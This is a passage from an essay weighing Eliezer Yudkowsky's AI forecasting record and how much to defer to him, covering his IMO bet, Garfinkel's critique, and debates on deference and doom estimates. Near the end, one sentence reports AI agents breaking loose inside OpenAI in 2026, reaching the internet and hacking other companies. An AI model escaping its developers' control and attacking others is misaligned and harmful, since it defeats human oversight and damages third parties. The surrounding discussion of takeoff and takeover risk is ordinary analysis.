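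He also accused Jotto999 of applying the standard unevenly by promoting a list of Yudkowsky's mistakes that were no easier to score than his successes. Jotto999 replied that an unscorable statement can still turn out to be wrong, and that Yudkowsky invited the criticism by telling people how well he was anticipating events. That is fair, but then Yudkowsky's unscored successes have to count as well.

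### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky did have one public forecast that met most of Jotto999's conditions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects AI to advance more smoothly than Yudkowsky does, set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). In November 2021, the two had looked for a near-term event they disagreed about. They settled on whether an AI system built before the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, would win a gold medal under its time limits in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and Christiano later treated his figure as exactly 16%.

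They were competing for credit, which Christiano measured in bits. A forecaster earned one bit by giving twice as much probability as the other did to what happened.

- If an AI won gold, the ratio would be 0.16/0.08 = 2, so Yudkowsky would gain log₂ 2 = 1 bit.
- If none did, the ratio would be 0.92/0.84 ≈ 1.10, so Christiano would gain log₂ 1.10 ≈ 0.13, or about an eighth of a bit.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model had worked through two four-and-a-half-hour sessions without tools or the internet and had written its proofs in ordinary language. Google also announced a gold-medal result.

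The terms were somewhat unclear. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, but Christiano said in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had meant an AI built before the contest. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

So Yudkowsky won, but the win is weak evidence about his forecasting in general. He had thought failure about five times as likely as success. Christiano had suspected that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%, and one reader who posted 30% earned 0.9 bits more than Yudkowsky by the same arithmetic. Christiano also thought the question had little bearing on their deeper disagreements. Still, Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff (a rapid move from roughly human ability to far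 beyond it) from 30% to 50%. Yudkowsky had also lost his bets with his friend John by expecting too little of AI, so he has not always erred in the same direction.

### Garfinkel's six examples

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote the list that Jotto999 had promoted. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (19 June 2022), he argued that people should defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He called Yudkowsky's record "at best fairly mixed" and thought it showed a tendency to express dramatic views with too much confidence. He still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and noted that Yudkowsky often warns against deference.

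Garfinkel put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage, and believed Yudkowsky put it close to 100%. One commenter had heard secondhand that Yudkowsky's estimate was 99.99%. Another guessed that it was about 95%, reasoning that the higher figure left out "miracles", meaning the possibility that Yudkowsky was being too pessimistic.

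Garfinkel described his six examples as cherry-picked and said a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought it was fair to focus on them because Yudkowsky is so widely respected and often draws attention to his own successes. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disliked the post and answered it point by point.

The earliest example comes from an essay Yudkowsky finished in 1999, when he was about 20. He guessed that molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He was virtually certain that people would misuse it and thought it powerful enough to destroy the planet, so he wanted superintelligent AI to come first. As Garfinkel understands it, this goal was a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded, and the institute at first planned to build AGI itself.

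Habryka compared this to digging up somebody's school essays, since Yudkowsky has disowned what he wrote in those years. Bensinger added that Yudkowsky wrote most of the essay at 17, and that Eric Drexler, the leading authority on nanotechnology, had been guessing 2015. A modest teenager who deferred to Drexler would have been wrong too. Garfinkel rejected the comparison with a school essay because Yudkowsky had started an organisation to prevent the disaster he wrote about. Garfinkel also thought the forecast was strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's present one about AI. The date was plainly wrong, and it remains part of Yudkowsky's record even though he has disowned it, but a mistake he made at 20 is weaker evidence about his judgment in his forties than a recent one would be.

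In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his own small team to build an AI that would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Habryka pointed out that Yudkowsky had called the date "only a guess". Garfinkel also said that the institute had announced a new programming language for the project, Flare, and promised it would solve problems no other language realistically could. Gwern Branwen, a writer who had followed Yudkowsky since about 2003, thought Flare ludicrous but said almost no work went into it.

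This forecast also failed. The team built no such system, and today's leading models came from training neural networks on enormous amounts of data, a method that did not draw on the team's designs. A defender noted that in 1999, when most people gave AGI in the 2020s almost no chance, Yudkowsky's best estimate for superhuman AI was 2020. In late 2026 that guess looks several years early, but much closer than most people's.

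### "A brain in a box in a basement"

Garfinkel's third example is the most important, because it concerns how AI would develop. In a long debate with Robin Hanson that began in 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a small programming team finding some deep new insights, going down to the basement and writing an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, which would then improve extremely fast. When Hanson mentioned economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right except for the final stage, once the AI had nanotechnology. He expected some years of work before a critical point and several orders of magnitude of improvement after it.

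Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's reasons were far too weak to support such a forecast. One was that a person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind can't be very long. Garfinkel granted this, but a short program may still need vast computing power to run or train. Another was that small changes in brain design seem to have separated humans from chimpanzees, but this too leaves open how much computation the better design requires.

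Gwern thought that the following decade had favoured Yudkowsky. A few dozen lines of code now describe a general architecture that works in many fields, whereas Hanson had expected progress to come from many specialised modules. Bensinger agreed that Hanson's predictions had been terrible, but conceded that Yudkowsky had underestimated the computing power AGI would need and overestimated the importance of an AI improving itself. Habryka had initially cited Christiano against Hanson, but Christiano corrected him, saying that Hanson's dates for AI looked bad but that the world looked more like Hanson's predictions than Yudkowsky's on how continuous progress would be and whether one small project could pull far ahead.

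As of late 2026, the forecast about computing power is wrong, because the leading developers train their models in data centres that cost billions of dollars. The forecast about small teams has also failed so far. Fewer than ten people built GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and Habryka argued in 2022 that teams of that size could still push the field forward, but the companies at the frontier now employ thousands of people.

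Yudkowsky's forecast that AI would advance suddenly is harder to judge. By Habryka's summary, Yudkowsky expected AI to go from human ability to far beyond it in weeks to months, Christiano in less than ten years, and Hanson in decades. Christiano answered that his view was broadly similar to Hanson's, and that neither side had been concrete enough in the debate to be sure.

Yudkowsky pictured one project leaping ahead over a few weeks. So far AI has instead improved through a long series of models from competing companies, which counts somewhat against his picture but doesn't rule out a sudden jump later. Even if that jump comes, he will still have been wrong to expect it from a small project in a basement.

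### The disputed arguments

The next two examples are arguments rather than forecasts. In the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50%. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's arguments at the time could not support so high a figure, mainly because they assumed a very fast takeoff without establishing it. Habryka replied that the core argument works whether takeoff lasts a week or a few years, and that Yudkowsky had if anything been underconfident. Garfinkel then quoted a 2016 exchange between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan, in which Yudkowsky listed rapid gains in capability as one of three premises. So speed was part of the argument, but the premise was loose enough to include a takeoff lasting years. People still disagree about how strong the argument is.

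Coherence arguments start from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny each time to swap for a fruit they prefer. After three swaps they have the fruit they started with and are three pennies poorer. Anyone who avoids all such losses must choose as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, a score for how good each outcome is. Yudkowsky put this argument at the front of a 2016 introduction to AI risk, and Garfinkel took that as a sign that Yudkowsky considered it one of his strongest.

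One problem with the coherence argument is that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches forever maximises a function that gives twitching the top score, but it threatens nobody. Rohin Shah, whose critique Garfinkel had cited, clarified in the comments that he rejected only the argument that intelligence implies coherence and that coherence implies a dangerous pursuit of goals. He was more sympathetic to the argument that people build AI to get things done, that such systems will probably have separate beliefs and goals, and that bad goals would be disastrous. Habryka said that Yudkowsky had never claimed the mathematical theorem was enough by itself. No event has settled this dispute, so it is a poor basis for judging anyone's forecasting record.

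Finally, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account. Yudkowsky's essays about his youth mostly explain why he was slow to see that AI would be dangerous, not why his dates were wrong. Habryka answered that Yudkowsky had disowned his early views dozens of times, and could hardly apologise for arguments he still believed. He also found a passage in which Yudkowsky discussed his early dates for AI and nanotechnology, though he admitted it was obscure. Yudkowsky had also acknowledged that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, and that he lost money betting against the speed of its improvement. Garfinkel overstated his complaint, but he was right that it's hard to find Yudkowsky explaining how the failed dates changed the way he forecasts.

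### Right and still overconfident

One commenter also cited Yudkowsky's certainty about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. A former physicist replied that Yudkowsky was right and so deserved more credit for being sure. Christiano also leaned towards many worlds, but objected to Yudkowsky comparing it to the claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, because we could be badly wrong about physics and still be right about the Sun.

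The commenter gave an example with invented numbers, in which the evidence supports 99.9% confidence in many worlds and Yudkowsky says 99.99999%. The extra confidence raises his score by about 0.001 bits if many worlds is true and lowers it by about 13 bits if not. A person can therefore be far too confident for years with almost no effect on their score, as long as they are right each time.

### What Garfinkel took back

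In the same discussion, Garfinkel posted a long list of second thoughts. He said he had not properly defended his main claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky, and should either have done so or offered the examples only as evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He also said he should have explained that he had picked the examples that came to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists. He wrote that he would now claim only that high confidence in a fast takeoff was unreasonable in the 2000s, and that he might drop the coherence example.

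Garfinkel stood by the rest of his argument. He still saw a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions in Yudkowsky's record, and denied that being first to take an idea seriously makes someone the best judge of it. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to judging a pioneer by this method. Garfinkel also argued that needless belief in imminent doom does harm by distorting priorities, making people miserable and perhaps leading someone to do something terrible. He took the reaction to "Death with Dignity" as proof of how much people defer to Yudkowsky, since he thought the essay contained no substantial new arguments. Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words of argument in the preceding months. But he agreed that people deferred to Yudkowsky too much and that it was reasonable to discuss his record publicly.

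The claim that Yudkowsky had held such a belief "at each stage" of his career held up less well. Habryka noted that the two clearest failures came from the same very early stage. The later examples combine a mistaken picture of how AI would be built with arguments that remain unresolved, so they are weaker evidence of a lifelong pattern.

Nobody can yet score Yudkowsky's forecast of extinction. He has an even-odds bet with Caplan, for $100 adjusted for inflation, on whether the world will have ended by 1 January 2030, but the odds are a poor measure of his confidence because nobody could collect if the world ended. One reader of Garfinkel's post argued that survival can't count against someone who predicts extinction, because if the prediction had come true we wouldn't be here to notice. Another asked him to imagine being tied up beside a friend who is sure that a device across the room is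 a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding each minute. If the friend is right, they have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being alive after ten minutes, so surviving that long is strong evidence that the friend is wrong. The first reader conceded the point. The argument works because the friend said how soon the bomb was likely to explode. If a forecaster won't name a year, each year that passes is only very weak evidence against the forecast.

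## How much weight to give a confident pioneer

Richard Ngo downvoted Garfinkel's post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* because he objected to its method, though he agreed that some people defer too much to Yudkowsky and that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. In a comment, he argued that anyone who breaks new ground will make visible mistakes, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought most other researchers had no such list of errors because they had made few large claims, and that hindsight makes it easy to forget how many foolish things they might have said if they had invented the arguments themselves.

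Ngo also thought that counting errors favours people who keep their own opinion out of their forecasts. Suppose two researchers each judge from their own reasoning that an event is 90% likely. The first forecasts 90%, while the second allows for all the sceptics she knows and forecasts 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the first has a squared error of 0.81 and the second 0.09, although their own reasoning was equally bad. The second made the better forecast, but her listeners learned little from it that they couldn't have learned from the sceptics directly. Ngo feared a cycle in which people defer to others who are themselves deferring, while critics pick out the original thinkers' worst moments until nobody listens to those thinkers. He ended with "Modesty epistemology delenda est", adapting the Roman senator Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed.

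A cascade of this kind can distort a group's opinion permanently. Suppose a pioneer announces 90%, and ten people whose own impression is 10% then speak in turn. Each averages their impression with every estimate announced so far. The first gets (90 + 10)/2 = 50%. The second gets (90 + 50 + 10)/3 = 50%, and so does everyone after that. A newcomer finds ten people who agree on 50%, although the average of the eleven original impressions is about 17%.

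Garfinkel also worried about cascades, but thought they were spreading Yudkowsky's alarm, especially among newcomers. A reassuring first speaker would distort the group's views just as badly. Lewis's advice to share one's own impression would prevent both problems. Ngo suggested that Yudkowsky may already do this, which would make him look more overconfident than colleagues who report their all-things-considered beliefs.

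Cascades also weaken what Ngo considered the best evidence for Yudkowsky, that effective altruists moved strongly towards his views over a decade. That shift is impressive if they examined his arguments and found them sound, but much less so if they were following him or one another.

Garfinkel replied that Ngo had shown Yudkowsky to be an unusually innovative thinker, which Garfinkel had never denied. Whether to give unusual weight to Yudkowsky's probabilities is a separate question. By 2022 effective altruists already took AI risk seriously, and they needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

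All else being equal, Garfinkel would defer somewhat more to pioneers, since they have had longer to think. But they may be attached to their theory, and they may have been early only because they were too confident. If a hundred people look at the same weak evidence, the first to warn others will probably be someone who overrates it. People who were persuaded later have at least shown that they can change their minds. Garfinkel's example was Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who publicly dismissed AI risk, was later persuaded it was real, and wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong.

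### The exchange with Rohin Shah

Ngo wrote that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, not which probabilities to adopt. Rohin Shah thought this was true for researchers but not for people who must make decisions now, such as funders choosing between work on AI and work on pandemics.

Preventing a pandemic from killing everyone only helps if AI wouldn't have killed them anyway, so the value of pandemic prevention is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of AI doom. Shah had heard that Yudkowsky's p was 99.99%, which would cut the value 10,000-fold. Shah's own p, below 50%, would cut it less than twofold.

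The exact figure matters a great deal here. Raising it from another commenter's guess of 95% to 99.99% cuts the value of the pandemic work by a further factor of 500, whereas raising it from 5% to 50% doesn't quite halve that value. A funder who wanted to defer to Yudkowsky would need to know whether he meant 95% or 99.99%.

Ngo objected that Shah was deferring to Yudkowsky one question at a time. If Yudkowsky thinks that more money would do little to prevent an AI catastrophe, someone who adopts his probability of doom but not his view of how much money would help may make a choice he would never recommend. Shah answered that plenty of things would still be worth funding on Yudkowsky's view, such as paying influential people millions of dollars to spend a week on the arguments.

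They also discussed a hypothetical organisation devoted to improving Yudkowsky's health, so that he could do more work. Ngo thought its value depended mainly on whether a few key claims behind Yudkowsky's research were true. Suppose Yudkowsky gives those claims 90% and everybody else gives them 10%. Ngo halved Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence and gave him 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

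This is about twice the 0.1 that a funder would reach by ignoring Yudkowsky. Ngo thought a factor of two was negligible beside the other uncertainties in funding alignment research. Another commenter replied that a twofold difference can reverse a decision when a policy has both large benefits and large harms, as many nuclear policies do.

Shah mainly objected that Ngo had left out how much good the project would do if the claims were true. He guessed that Yudkowsky would expect his own work, given more energy and better project management, to cut the risk of extinction by perhaps 10 percentage points, and the rest of the field's work to cut it by no more than 0.01. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much. If he had, and everyone else expected the project to cut the risk by only 0.01 points, the project would still look valuable after halving Yudkowsky's figure and keeping his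 weight at 30%. The expected benefit would be 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 1.5 points, which is 150 times what everyone else expects.

So Ngo was right that the credence moves little, but Shah was right that the decision can change completely. The second calculation has a serious weakness, though, because nearly all of the 1.5 points come from Yudkowsky's own estimate of his importance. Giving that estimate only 1% of the weight would still raise the expected benefit sixfold. Anyone who claims large enough stakes can dominate a calculation like this, whether or not they are right.

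### Taking advice instead of probabilities

During the exchange Ngo moved towards a different method, which he set out a few weeks later in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo, 2022). He proposes that people who can't reconcile two worldviews should combine the advice that follows from each, not the probabilities. A worldview might be a scientific paradigm, an ideology or one person's whole way of seeing things.

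He gives the example of someone deciding whether to apply to MIT. One adviser thinks she will almost certainly get in but regret going. Another thinks she has almost no chance but would love it. Suppose the first adviser puts her chance of admission at 90% and the value of going at −10, the second puts them at 5% and +100, and applying itself has a value of −10.

- On the first adviser's figures, applying is worth 0.9 × (−10) − 10 = −19.
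- On the second's, it is worth 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5.
- If she averages the chances (47.5%) and the values (+45) separately, she gets 0.475 × 45 − 10, or about +11.

Both advisers would tell her not to apply, but she would apply if she followed the averages. She could avoid this by averaging only the final values, −19 and −5. Ngo replies that people with different values have no common unit for adding them, and that whoever claims the largest stakes would again dominate the result.

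Ngo suggests imagining a parliament in which each worldview gets votes according to how useful its advice has been, and its delegate uses them on the decisions that matter most from that point of view. Calibration counts for less under this method, because someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 50% and someone who puts it at 90% may well recommend the same research. Ngo would give more credit for predictions that were novel and roughly right. Someone who never believes an extreme claim will usually be correct, but may miss the one or two that matter most.

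Shah accepted that this was a reasonable way to defer but thought the weights still mattered a lot. Cutting Yudkowsky's weight from 50% to 30% would redirect a fifth of a person's resources. Doubling it from 10% to 20% would send twice as many newcomers to study his approach to alignment.

They also disagreed about how to set the weights. Ngo thought Yudkowsky's past advice had mainly led people to start working on alignment much earlier, which was clearly good. Shah agreed that the effect was probably good but found it hard to measure. Several machine-learning researchers had told him "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky" put them off, and other writers might have drawn people to the subject anyway. Shah therefore thought people should also look at how reasonable someone's stated beliefs had been, which is weaker evidence but much easier to get.

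A commenter on LessWrong rejected Ngo's whole approach. He argued that most worldviews consist of a few strong claims about how things work and leave the rest open, so people can often combine them piece by piece. Yudkowsky's claim, for example, might be only that alignment requires two things that can't both be true. The commenter thought it more useful to examine that claim than to treat Yudkowsky as a black box that produces advice. If it conflicts with a claim of Shah's, and both have held up well elsewhere, one of them must be wrong in the case of alignment, and the honest response is to admit not knowing which. Ngo agreed that examining the claims is better when people have time, but he was writing about people who don't. The two ended up close to agreement.

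Ngo's method works best for things that people can divide, such as money or researchers' time. He admits that it struggles when one adviser says to go left and another says to go right, but he thinks real decisions usually leave room for compromise. Yudkowsky's main recommendation leaves very little room, because he wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligent AI, and a halt that bound only a fifth of the companies would achieve almost nothing. Governments would have to consider how likely the danger is to decide whether it justifies a halt.

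### Who else could be trusted

In a footnote to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel suggests giving a lot of weight to the average opinion of smart people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk. He concedes that this group may overestimate the danger, because people who are already worried are more likely to study it.

That objection applies less to superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

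But the superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress. In the first round, they typically gave only a 5% chance that an AI would score above 55% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by mid-2024. A model passed that score within a year. The Institute's 2025 follow-up also reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI experts gave it 8.6%. Yudkowsky's 16% forecast beats the superforecasters by 2.8 bits and the experts by 0.9 under the scoring rule in his bet with Christiano.

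Other forecasters had mixed results. In the summer of 2022, the median forecast on the prediction platform Hypermind was that the best AI would score 72.5% by the following June on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Metaculus users, whose forecasts Yudkowsky had mocked earlier that year, did much better and gave well-calibrated forecasts for both MMLU and MATH, though two questions are a small sample. The tournament's AI experts also came closer than its superforecasters, but they were probably overconfident.

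The superforecasters' misses are a good reason to distrust them about how fast AI will improve, but a much weaker reason to distrust them about extinction. Suppose a forecaster reaches 0.4% by combining a 40% chance that someone builds superhuman AI this century with a 1% chance that it then kills everyone. If she learns that someone will certainly build it, her estimate rises only to 1%. To get close to Yudkowsky's estimate, she would have to think superhuman AI much more likely to kill everyone once built. Faster progress might persuade her a little, since it leaves less time to solve alignment, but she can't tell from a mathematics score whether an AI would turn on people. The Institute found little relation between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of long-run risk.

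### The 2025 book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for the general public that became a bestseller. It argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog called the authors overconfident, but he mostly argued against their reasoning, without relying on other people's estimates. He gave his own probability for each step towards disaster, assuming the earlier ones had happened:

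- Someone builds superintelligent agents: 90%.
- Ordinary training fails to align them: 30%.
- More sophisticated methods fail too: 30%.
- No near miss leads people to shut the AI down in time: 40%.
- The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone: 80%.

Multiplying these gives 2.6%. He didn't find that reassuring. He thought his readers were much more likely to die this way than in a car accident, and urged them to consider working on alignment.

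Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that Bentham's Bulldog was more extreme than the average expert, and much more extreme than people he respects, such as Scott Alexander. In 2022 Garfinkel had told readers to give other researchers' estimates as much weight as Yudkowsky's. Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, was also appealing to other people's estimates, but to argue against an optimist.

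Harms also accused Bentham's Bulldog of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who split an event into many steps tend to give each a middling probability, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and forget how much each step should change their view of the next. Bentham's Bulldog knew of the fallacy and thought he had avoided it, but his result is very sensitive to the last of these mistakes. If ordinary training failed, that would suggest alignment was harder than expected. If better methods then failed 60% of the time instead of 30%, and people ignored near misses 70% of the time instead of 40%, his total would rise from 2.6% to about 9%. That is still far below Yudkowsky's estimate, which would require high probabilities at almost every step.

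*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. No worldwide ban followed. That counts somewhat against Bentham's Bulldog's hope that a near miss would scare people into stopping, although he may have been imagining something much worse.

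Alexander, who had defended modesty in 2017, was by 2026 arguing with the psychologist Steven Pinker over whether AI is dangerous at all. He had challenged Pinker to a public debate, but Pinker declined and published his reasons for thinking AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Pinker responded with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom. Neither man is an AI researcher, so their reputations give a reader little reason to defer to either.

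Deferring to a famous AI researcher isn't straightforward either. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI statement that Yudkowsky co-wrote, quotes two estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field. Hinton said that if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years at 10%. He also said, "I actually think the risk is more than 50%", without giving a date. If the lower figure already allows for other people's opinions, anyone who averages it with those opinions will count them twice.

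Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to take his word for any of this. Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky had spent a huge amount of time laying out his reasons so that others could judge them, and had often warned against too much deference. The 2017 essay is consistent with this, since Yudkowsky came to trust Anna Salamon's judgement only after seeing her proved right to his own detriment. Harms thinks that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has probably made a mistake, because no single book on a controversial subject should leave a reader extremely confident. He attributes the authors' pessimism to years of looking for solutions without finding any.
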